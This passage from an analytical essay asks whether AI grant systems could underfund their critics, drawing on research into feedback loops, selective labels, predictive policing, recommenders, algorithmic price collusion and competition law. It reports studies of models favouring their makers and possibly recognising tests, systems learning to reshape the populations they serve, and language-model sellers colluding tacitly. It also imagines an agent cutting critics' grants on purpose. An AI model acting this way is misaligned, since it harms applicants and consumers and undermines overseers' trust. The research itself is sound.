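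A difference of 0.12 points can decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, all the strong candidates used a small free model whose letters screeners scored lower, and all the weaker ones used a model whose letters screeners scored higher. This pushed 1.8 of 25 strong candidates off the shortlist, on top of about two who lost their places through noise in the scores. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features, such as how readable a letter was and how closely it matched the job advertisement, explained nearly all of the preference. They didn't test letters written by people, but they expect candidates who don't use AI at all to lose more.

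### From sceptics to critics

Nobody appears to have repeated the résumé test for sceptics on the models of late 2026. The tests of AI titles and cover letters include models from earlier that year, which still showed biases. The bigger gap is that even a newer test of sceptics would not show how models treat critics of a particular allocation system, who are not necessarily the same people. A software firm might sue over the ministry's system because it thinks it could build a better one, and a poet who distrusts all AI may never have heard of the system.

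Critics as a group would still receive less money if they wrote sceptically more often than others. Suppose that sceptical language in an application reduces a grant by 2%, and that 60% of critics use it but only 10% of other organisations do. Critics would then lose 1.2% on average and other organisations 0.2%, a difference of 1 percentage point. These figures are invented, and both the size of the reduction and how often each group writes sceptically would have to be measured. An application for money to treat patients may not mention AI at all, whereas the sceptics in the experiment stated their views in their introductions.

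The closest evidence on whether models penalise people for criticising one particular system comes from tests of whether models protect the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models rated how favourable the answers were. On a scale where 1 would mean that a model was completely favourable to its own maker and completely unfavourable to the rest, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear partiality.

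The causes of this partiality are unknown. A company may have trained its models to defend it, or the partiality may be a side effect of training on text written by its employees. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model developed its own goal of protecting its maker's reputation. At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. That could be real progress or coincidence, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test.

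If a ministry builds its system on one of the partial models, a published study of the system's errors may also be bad news for the model's maker. The model might rate the study as less convincing and give a lower score to the institute that wrote it. This is a guess, because Finke and Casper tested how models discuss stories, not how they treat the people who publish them. The model would also need information about the study and about the link between the ministry's system and the model's maker. An application may include neither, but an agent that can search the web could find both.

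A counterfactual probe could test whether a model treats sceptics of AI differently, by submitting the same case twice with only one attribute changed. One version of a grant application would mention that the applicant had sued over the AI system now scoring the application, and the other would mention a lawsuit over something unrelated, such as a building permit. The result isn't obvious, because a model trained not to retaliate unfairly might overcompensate and give the critic more money.

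## How allocations shape the data a system learns from

The second link in the chain is that the data fail to correct a bias against critics. Most allocation systems learn from results, but the grants also affect those results. A clinic with less money treats fewer patients, and an organisation that never opened for lack of a grant has no results. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. The loop can erase, preserve or enlarge a small error, depending on the details.

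### A ministry that starts out 1% wrong

Suppose every clinic, critic or not, treats one patient for each 1,000 it receives, and the ministry pays a clinic 1,000 for every patient the model predicts it will treat. The model predicts 100 patients for an ordinary clinic but, because of a quirk in the old files, only 99 for a critic. The critic gets 99,000 and treats 99 patients. At the end of the year the engineers compare forecasts with results and find no error. They retrain the model on the new results, it predicts 99 again, and the shortfall of 1,000 never goes away.

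The error lasts because the ministry ignores funding when it looks at results. If it divided the number of patients treated by the funding received, it would find that critics and others both treat one patient per 1,000 of funding, and the next model would fund them equally.

A ministry that looks only at patient numbers may still avoid the error, depending on how much a cut reduces a clinic's work. In the table, every clinic would treat 100 patients with a full grant. In the middle case, donations pay for half of those patients. In the last case, the clinic spends the first 20,000 of its grant on rent and the rest on patients, at 800 each.

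| Year | Shortfall if all work depends on the grant | If donations cover half the patients | If rent takes the first 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,563 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 63 | 2,441 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 7,451 |

The clinics differ in persistence, the share of one round's shortfall that carries over into the next. Persistence is 50% for clinics with donations, 100% for clinics that rely entirely on the grant, and 125% for clinics that must pay rent first. Dividing patients by money would reduce it to about 25% even for the clinics that must pay rent first. Shortfalls can also accumulate without any learning if a clinic starts each year with fewer staff.

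### Results that nobody sees

Every critic in this example received some money, so the ministry could see how each one used it. Many funds instead pay some applicants and reject the rest. Researchers call the resulting data selective labels, because the outcome, or label, is available only for cases an earlier decision let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long known it as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

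Bail is a common example. Unless the judge releases a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Lending has the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that testing a model only on approved borrowers gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but go unobserved from outcomes that never occur. A patient has a disease whether or not a doctor tests for it, but a play that a theatre couldn't afford to stage has no audience figures.

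Selective labels make a system better at correcting generous mistakes than harsh ones. If the model overrates an applicant, the ministry pays, sees poor results and adjusts. If the model rejects an applicant it has underrated, the ministry gets no results that could reveal the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme case. In essence, every loan applicant would repay, but a bank's model scores a tenth of them slightly higher than the rest. The bank lends only to that tenth, and they all repay. When it retrains the model on these borrowers alone, the gap between the two groups becomes as wide as the model's settings allow. Retraining on all applicants would have closed the gap at once. The model is very crude, since it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. Still, the error grows even though the bank's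 decisions have no effect on who would repay.

A 1% bias against critics is harder to sustain through selective labels. In the earlier example of a fund with a cut-off, 46% of critics still received funding after the system took 1,000 off their scores. If that deduction were a mistake, the funded critics would beat their forecasts by 1,000 on average, and retraining on their results would correct the error. Selective labels protect an error mainly when it excludes almost all critics of a recognisable kind, such as legal-aid offices that bring test cases.

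Funding a few rejected applicants at random would supply the missing results. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cheaper method: training the model to perform well across a plausible range of outcomes for the rejected applicants. In their lending experiments, this worked nearly as well as retraining with complete data. But a ministry that already underrates critics might choose the range badly.

### When retraining settles down

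*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper works out the conditions under which repeated retraining converges when predictions have this effect.

Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear while that model is in use. At each round, the engineers choose the settings with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on the data that the previous model produced:

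θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

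With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal for the clinics, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Here ε is the number of patients a clinic loses when the model expects one fewer, which is the persistence in the table. Only the clinics with donations meet the condition, and only their shortfall fades.

A stable model can still be unfair. When ε is 1, every forecast comes true, so a shortfall of any size is stable. If two groups really do differ, the loop can exaggerate the difference even when it converges. In the earlier handling-cost example, critics lose 1,000 because they appeal more often. Suppose every 1,000 a critic loses raises its chance of appealing by two percentage points. That adds 80 to its expected cost, so the next model deducts another 80, which provokes a few more appeals, and so on until the shortfall settles at about 1,087. More data would not remove the shortfall,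 because critics really do cost more to handle.

### Sending police where they have already found crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a loop that produces much larger errors. In their model, one officer patrols either district A or district B each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.

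If the two districts have equal crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols is a random number drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. On average, it equals A's starting share, so slightly skewed records tend to stay slightly skewed. Chance also has a large effect when there are few records. If the urn starts with five balls of each colour, A's long-run share has a 95% chance of falling between 21% and 79%. With 500 of each, the range is 47% to 53%.

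Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols are more likely to find crime in one district than in another, that district's share of patrols approaches 100%. But this can take a very long time. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. A's records then grow roughly in proportion to B's records raised to the power 10/11. If the districts start with equal records and no record expires, B's records must grow about 30-billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols.

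The process is much faster if the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, in which each ball in the urn model had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the one of two neighbourhoods with more crime was getting all the patrols, though it had only 56.7% of their combined crime. Many ministries would also retrain mainly on recent years, for good reasons, and so lose the old records that slow the loop.

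Evidence that doesn't depend on the patrols greatly reduces the error. Suppose residents also report crimes at the true rates, 10% in A and 11% in B, and the police give these reports the same weight as officers' own findings. The formula then gives B 53.6% of the patrols, very near the correct 52.4%. Police can remove the rest of the error by discounting what they find in places they visit often. If the officer spends nine days in ten in A, the system would discard nine in ten of the crimes he finds there and one in ten of those he finds in B. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right shares. But the method assumes that residents' reports reflect real crime rates, which they often don't.

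A ministry's equivalent of residents' reports might be regional health statistics, which cover patients whether or not their clinic has a grant. They would show that a town with underfunded critics was getting sicker, but might not show which organisation could have prevented it.

### What recommender systems show

Researchers have studied these loops most in recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or products that people see and learn from what they click. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained a recommender once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every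 step on the choices it had influenced, the overlap kept growing with no added benefit to users. Users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap, probably because the systems represented unusual tastes poorly.

In a simulation, the researchers decide how users react. Field experiments on real feeds have found small effects, and often none. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and showed some Facebook users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the results of the second change.

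More targeted changes have had some effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked volunteers' X feeds for a week, and 1,256 people completed the experiment. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and adding such posts cooled them by 2.5. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 participants. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for partisan violence.

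*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to lasting errors. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between parties.

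Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was switched off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the early Meta results are less reassuring than they seemed, because switching off an algorithm does not measure the effects it has already had. Similarly, if a ministry restored its old formula after some critics had closed, that would not measure what the new formula had already done.

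None of these field experiments tested the whole loop. A few thousand participants barely affect the data on which a platform trains its models, and they don't lead other people to change what they post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the latter point about the Meta study of chronological feeds. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing the loop, with a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised.

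Newer recommenders may also start with a bias of their own. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), Pagan, Barrie and colleagues repeatedly had three language models pick the best ten of 100 posts. On posts from X, the models chose left-leaning writers disproportionately often, although they saw only the text. Hiding the writers' politics would therefore not help, just as deleting the "critic" field did not help the ministry.

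Recommenders change what people notice and perhaps what they like, whereas allocation systems change what people can do. Someone with a skewed feed can still look elsewhere, but a clinic that has lost a nurse can't treat her patients. The effect of a grant on measured results is therefore probably stronger than the effect of a feed on opinions. But a ministry that makes annual grants gets only ten rounds of feedback in a decade, while a platform can retrain far more often. The ministry can also compare results with money spent, whereas a platform can't easily find out what its users would have liked without its recommendations.

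### Systems rewarded over many years

A system rewarded over a long period can increase its reward by changing the population it deals with. One that merely retrains can still harm critics, but it doesn't choose grants to influence next year's data.

Suppose a deep cut would make a critic close, and a quiet clinic that does equally good work would take its place. The critic would certainly appeal before closing, which would cost the ministry 4,000 instead of the expected 1,200. From the second year on, the ministry would save 1,000 a year in expected appeals. A system scored on one year's costs would lose 2,800 by making the cut, so it has no reason to make it. A system scored on the same costs over ten years would gain 6,200.

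Even a system scored purely on accuracy can have this incentive, as a small example from Perdomo and colleagues implies. Suppose one group's projects succeed 60% of the time and another's 40% when the model forecasts 50% for both, and each ten-point rise in a forecast raises that group's success rate by three points. Ordinary retraining settles on forecasts of about 64% and 36%, which match the resulting success rates. Forecasts of 75% and 25% would be too extreme, since they move the actual rates only to 67.5% and 32.5%, but their average squared error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when success rates are further from 50%. If the groups were equally good to begin with, retraining and minimizing long-run error would both end up treating them alike, so in this example minimizing long-run error exaggerates a real difference but doesn't create one.

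Engineers can introduce a long horizon by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave simple programs a choice between two actions, one of which lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. They trained the programs to maximise only the current round's score, and with ordinary training the programs almost always avoided that action. When the researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best, the programs often learned to take it, because copies that did so tended to score higher and be duplicated. A longer horizon was not the only cause, since one method without this selection also led programs to take the action in some runs.

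They repeated the exercise with a simulated news recommender. By design, readers grew more interested in whatever topics the recommender showed them, and those who disliked its choices visited less. Selecting among copies of the recommender made it more accurate, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems may not learn to cause it.

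A company that supplies grant software could set up the same kind of selection. Suppose it runs 20 versions in 20 regions, each retrained yearly and with no long-term aim, and every three years keeps the versions with the fewest complaints. If a version's grant cuts force its critics to close, its region produces few complaints, so the company would tend to keep that version. It would also tend to keep a version that satisfied its critics with larger grants. With so few regions, luck might matter more than either effect. Any resulting steering would still be unintended. An AI agent that worked out for itself that closing critics saves money, and cut their grants for that reason, would have intent in the full sense.

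Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies between environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tasks but not in the news simulation. The grant company could likewise move its versions to new regions every year, but it would first have to realise that its method of choosing among them had created an incentive for them to change who applies.

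## How separate systems can lean the same way without agreeing

The third step is that the systems of a critic's other funders, such as a city council or a private foundation, also give it lower scores. Nobody seems to have tested this for critics, but economists have studied a similar problem with prices for years. Competing sellers' algorithms can settle on high prices without being told to and without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit or algorithmic collusion. It is one kind of tacit coordination, in which separate systems settle on the same behaviour without any agreement.

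### Learning to punish a price cut

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers that left their pricing to Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each seller's program could choose among 15 prices and remembered the two prices from the previous round. It kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, which makes 3,375 estimates. After every round it revised one of them:

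new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs started by choosing prices at random, then relied more and more on their estimates. Nobody told them how customers react to prices or suggested that they cooperate.

Each unit cost the sellers 1. Two sellers who each cared only about the current round would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs usually settled between these prices. With typical settings, they earned 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

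Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if the sellers also have a scheme that makes price cuts unprofitable. To look for such a scheme, they waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. In the next round the other program cut its price too. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it lowered its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut typically lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

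Programs that couldn't remember the last round, and so couldn't punish anyone, earned little more than competitive profits. Programs that put little weight on the future did no better.

### High prices without punishment

Later work found that prices can rise even if the sellers' algorithms ignore each other completely. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers using bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among several options and learn only from their own results. Each algorithm tested prices as if its seller were alone in the market. By the demand formula in the paper, where the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80, a seller's profit per round is:

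| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

Each algorithm earns more by charging 0.40 than 0.80, whichever of these prices its rival charges. But if both happen to test the same price in each round, each records a profit of 0.192 at 0.80 and 0.144 at 0.40, and so estimates that 0.80 is more profitable. Neither ever gets data on what it would earn by charging 0.40 while the other charges 0.80.

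The algorithms moved together like this when profits contained little random noise. The two sellers' final prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of these simulations, compared with 3% of those with a lot of noise. The low-noise prices were also close to the monopoly price. Competition returned when both sellers instead used an algorithm that picked a random price 1% of the time.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) proved a more general result for a game with only a high and a low price. Two identical bandit algorithms with no randomness always end up charging the high price. If both keep making some random choices forever, they never settle on the high price in the long run, and if the randomness fades over time, they sometimes do. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a similar statistical link between Q-learning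 programs and finds that monitoring the rival plays only a limited role in it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures had their sharpest shifts within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, as expected. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method and results of this study, which they wrote with two colleagues, in an article with the same title.

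Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15%, but stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station was more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

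Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt. A brand could have changed other things at the same time, but that wouldn't easily explain why margins rose only where all the local rivals had adopted too. It is less clear how the software raised margins, because the researchers couldn't see which product each station used. Separate programs may have learned to coordinate, or competitors may simply have bought the same one. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out. The difference also matters for grants, because only a shared product could have this effect without any strategy.

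### Language models as sellers

Critics doubt that the Q-learning experiments describe what a real firm would do. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm's goals, and that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm. With medium settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle. That is about 97 years for a firm that changes its price every hour, or 19 months for one that changes it every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier.

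The objection about time largely doesn't apply to language models, because their training gives them a lot of business knowledge before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market and told each in plain words to maximise long-run profit. The models had access to each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was an AI. Within 300 rounds they were charging well above the competitive price.

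The researchers also compared two sets of instructions. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to high prices, but prices were much higher with the first and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Models given the first set still answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so a lack of information did not explain the difference. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* similarly warns that ordinary business phrases such as "maximize revenue" can speed up tacit collusion.

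The models' written plans explain part of the effect. Models given the first set of instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. When Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set a substantially higher price. Nobody knows what in the models' training produced these plans.

It is unclear whether more capable models collude less. Keystone, a consultancy, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds, while the older GPT-4o took longer and sometimes never reached it. But Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, which is much newer than either model. Models also colluded tacitly without being told to in other simulations, which are summarised in Stanford Law School's *New Article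 in Stanford Computational Antitrust* (2026).

The objection that the sellers are too alike is harder to answer. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model and running each combination of sellers ten times. They told "patient" models to value future profit and "short-sighted" models to care only about the current round.

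| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price for two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient models | 2.00 | 36% |
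| Four patient models | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient models | 1.51 | 3% |

When sellers differed in patience or data, the price increase shrank by more than half. A short-sighted seller has no reason to pass up a quick gain, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to punish it. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also tried sellers with different pricing agents and still found high prices, so variety doesn't always prevent them.

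The percentages understate how far the five sellers' prices were above the competitive level. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but more sellers should push the competitive price down. If the other settings stayed the same, the paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, and their prices were still about 15% above that. By the same formula, the three sellers' price of 2.00 was the full monopoly price.

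These experiments show that tacit coordination is possible with ordinary instructions, but not how common it is in real markets, where firms differ in many of these ways at once.

### When everyone asks the same model

Sellers who use the same AI may lean the same way without any strategy. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two sellers ask one AI whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. In each round, the AI leans towards high or low prices. Each seller's recommendation matches that lean with probability ρ and is otherwise the opposite. The provider occasionally retrains the AI on both sellers' results, so that it leans high more often if high recommendations earned more than low ones.

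Suppose that each seller earns 2 if both charge the low price and 3 if both charge the high one. If they choose differently, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. When ρ is high, a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival who was told the same, so high recommendations tend to earn 3. When ρ is low, the rival often undercuts, and high recommendations do badly. If r stands for half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, the dividing line is

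ρ* = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) / r))

In this example, r is 1.5 and ρ* is about 79%. Below that threshold, prices end up low wherever the AI starts. At 90%, an AI that starts out leaning high in less than about 8% of rounds drifts to low prices, but one that starts above 8% ends up leaning high 92% of the time. At 100%, the AI always ends up recommending high prices.

Firms generally want advice that is consistent and reproducible, which means a high ρ. The consistency that makes a model reliable also makes its users' prices move together. Cao and Hu add that infrequent retraining makes the outcome more predictable, because large batches of data average out the luck that might otherwise have pushed prices down. In the abstract of their June revision, retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), they write that using different providers, adding randomness to the advice or following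 it less often all push the market back towards competition.

The upward drift in this model depends on the provider learning from both sellers' profits, and not every seller would share that data. But prices can move together without any retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a separate model, that consumers are worse off when firms' predictions are more correlated. Firms' predictions could become correlated just by training on similar data or starting from similar models.

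### Being refused everywhere

Pricing is one case of a broader problem called monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or data and so make the same errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021. Widespread use of identical algorithms, as Cao and Hu summarise their result, can make decisions worse because everyone misses the same opportunities.

When employers share an algorithm, more good applicants can be rejected everywhere, even if the algorithm is the most accurate one available. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 1% of good applicants are rejected by both. If the employers switch to a shared model that wrongly rejects 8%, each makes fewer mistakes, but both now reject the same 8% of good applicants.

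Critics would face the same problem with funders. In the earlier example of a fund with a cut-off, taking 1,000 off critics' scores lowered the share of them that passed from 50% to 46%. Now suppose there are five such funds, all with this bias:

| | Other organisations refused by all five | Critics refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated scores | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| One shared score | 50% | 54% |

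Critics lose 8% of their expected grants whether the five funds' scores are unrelated or all five share one score. But sharing one leaves far more organisations with nothing, and most of them are not critics. The bias against critics raises their risk of being refused everywhere by 1.5 percentage points when the scores are unrelated, and by four points when the funds share one. Real funders would fall somewhere in between, since even human reviewers agree to some extent about which applications are good.

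The table also assumes that all five funders are biased against critics. If their models were independent, some might favour critics, for example by giving them money to reduce complaints. A critic could then make up at one fund what it lost at another. A shared model removes this protection because any bias has the same direction everywhere.

Buying from different companies restores the protection only if their models make different mistakes. In the résumé experiment described earlier, seven models from four companies all marked down applicants who were sceptical of AI. Cao and Hu give three reasons why different companies' models may resemble each other: companies train them on largely the same public text, use similar standards for what counts as a helpful answer, and often train smaller models to imitate the leading ones. Black and colleagues (2022), whom Cao and Hu also discuss, are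 more optimistic, because models that are equally accurate overall can still disagree about individual people, so buyers often have a real choice.

Small differences between systems may not stop them from leaning the same way. *The Symmetry Trap* studies games in which agents do better by choosing differently from each other, much as five funders might do better if they didn't all back the same clinics. Identical agents get stuck in a poor outcome, and diversity helps only above a certain threshold. Similarly, Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller model colluded almost as well as two equal ones. If five funders gave one model slightly different instructions, their nominally separate systems could therefore behave almost like one.

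### Do funders have a reason to coordinate?

Sellers benefit from each other's high prices. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, a seller charging 0.40 earns 0.240 if its rival charges 0.80, but only 0.144 if the rival also charges 0.40. A foundation gains nothing comparable when the ministry underfunds a critic. If anything, it has a reason to give the critic more, because a good clinic that others have underfunded can probably do more with an extra grant.

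Appeals are a partial exception. If the ministry's cuts force a legal-aid office to lay off its lawyers, the city council may face fewer appeals too. But the council would then do best to leave the cuts to the ministry and keep funding whatever the council finds useful. The ministry also has no obvious way to punish a council that treats critics fairly, whereas a seller can punish a rival by cutting its own price.

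Annual grants are also too infrequent for this kind of learning. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, two patient language models took 195 rounds on average to settle on a high price. At one round of grants a year, that would take 195 years. Systems that assign shifts or adjust prices many times a day could learn much faster, so the analogy is less far-fetched for platforms than for ministries.

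The likelier route is therefore a shared model or shared data, and neither requires the funders to gain anything. Shared data can spread a bias even between funders with completely different models. In the earlier example, a clinic's shortfall halved every year because donations paid for half of its patients. If the donor is a foundation whose own system also bases its grants on last year's patient numbers, the shortfall stops shrinking. The ministry's first wrong cut of 1% leads to 0.5% fewer patients, so in the second year both funders give 0.5% too little, even though the foundation had no bias of its own. The clinic again treats 0.5% fewer patients than it should, and both funders' shortfalls stay at 0.5% for good.

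Only the supplier of a shared system gains from weak critics everywhere. A research institute that proves the system unreliable threatens the supplier's contracts with the ministry, the council and the foundation. The supplier might bias the system against such critics on purpose, or by accident if it keeps whichever version attracts the fewest complaints, as the grant-software company did in the earlier example.

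### What competition law can reach

Tacit collusion has been hard to police since long before AI, because competition law works mainly by banning agreements. In the United States, competitors who agree to use the same pricing algorithm break the law, but sellers who independently arrive at the same high price generally don't. Courts look for "plus factors", meaning signs of an agreement beyond the parallel prices, such as regular communication or actions that would make no sense for a firm on its own. Douglas and colleagues point out that prices rise in their simulations without any of these signs. Authorities otherwise rely mainly on blocking mergers that would leave too few competitors.

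American cases have so far focused on software that competitors share. The Justice Department alleged that the company RealPage let landlords pool sensitive rent data and align their rents. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against customers who had sued Las Vegas hotels for all using the same pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore its recommendations, though they usually followed them. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp says he thinks the court was wrong and prefers the Justice Department's approach. California has since amended its antitrust law to forbid distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. Hovenkamp expects the hotel case would have come out differently under that law.

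None of this clearly covers separate language models that each drift towards higher prices on their own. The Justice Department has at least warned companies that they must understand their pricing technology. Daniel Glad, a department official, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in 2026 remarks that Fish and colleagues quote.

EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices" between companies, including some informal contacts, and UK law has a similar ban. In 2023 Clark and Ershov concluded that a company that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most jurisdictions. Official advisers had already considered changing the law. Germany's Monopoly Commission suggested in 2018 that, if evidence of harm emerged, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and the law might also cover the algorithms' suppliers.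 A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if algorithms turned out to coordinate on their own. The German petrol study and the language-model experiments are the kind of evidence these advisers were waiting for, but the basic test in the EU and the UK is still whether companies agreed or were in contact. Economists have proposed that regulators instead test the algorithms, for example by simulating a rival's price cut to see whether an algorithm punishes it.

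These laws would give little help to a critic that five funders had marked down. They mostly protect customers from businesses, so they usually wouldn't cover a ministry or a city council handing out public money. Some of the remedies could also backfire. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting data-sharing between competitors, which makes sense for sellers. But a foundation that knew what the ministry had paid the clinic could work out that the clinic's patient numbers fell because its funding did, and correct the error instead of copying it. Discrimination law is probably a better fit, since the unions in the Deliveroo case did not have to prove intent or an agreement. Each funder's system would still have to be challenged separately, though, and a 1% shortfall is much harder to prove than the loss of most of a rider's shifts.

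## When small shortfalls add up and when they fade

If every funder pays a critic 1% too little, the critic is only 1% poorer. The fourth step in the chain is that such shortfalls build up over the years. Whether they do depends mainly on persistence, the share of a shortfall that carries over from one year to the next.

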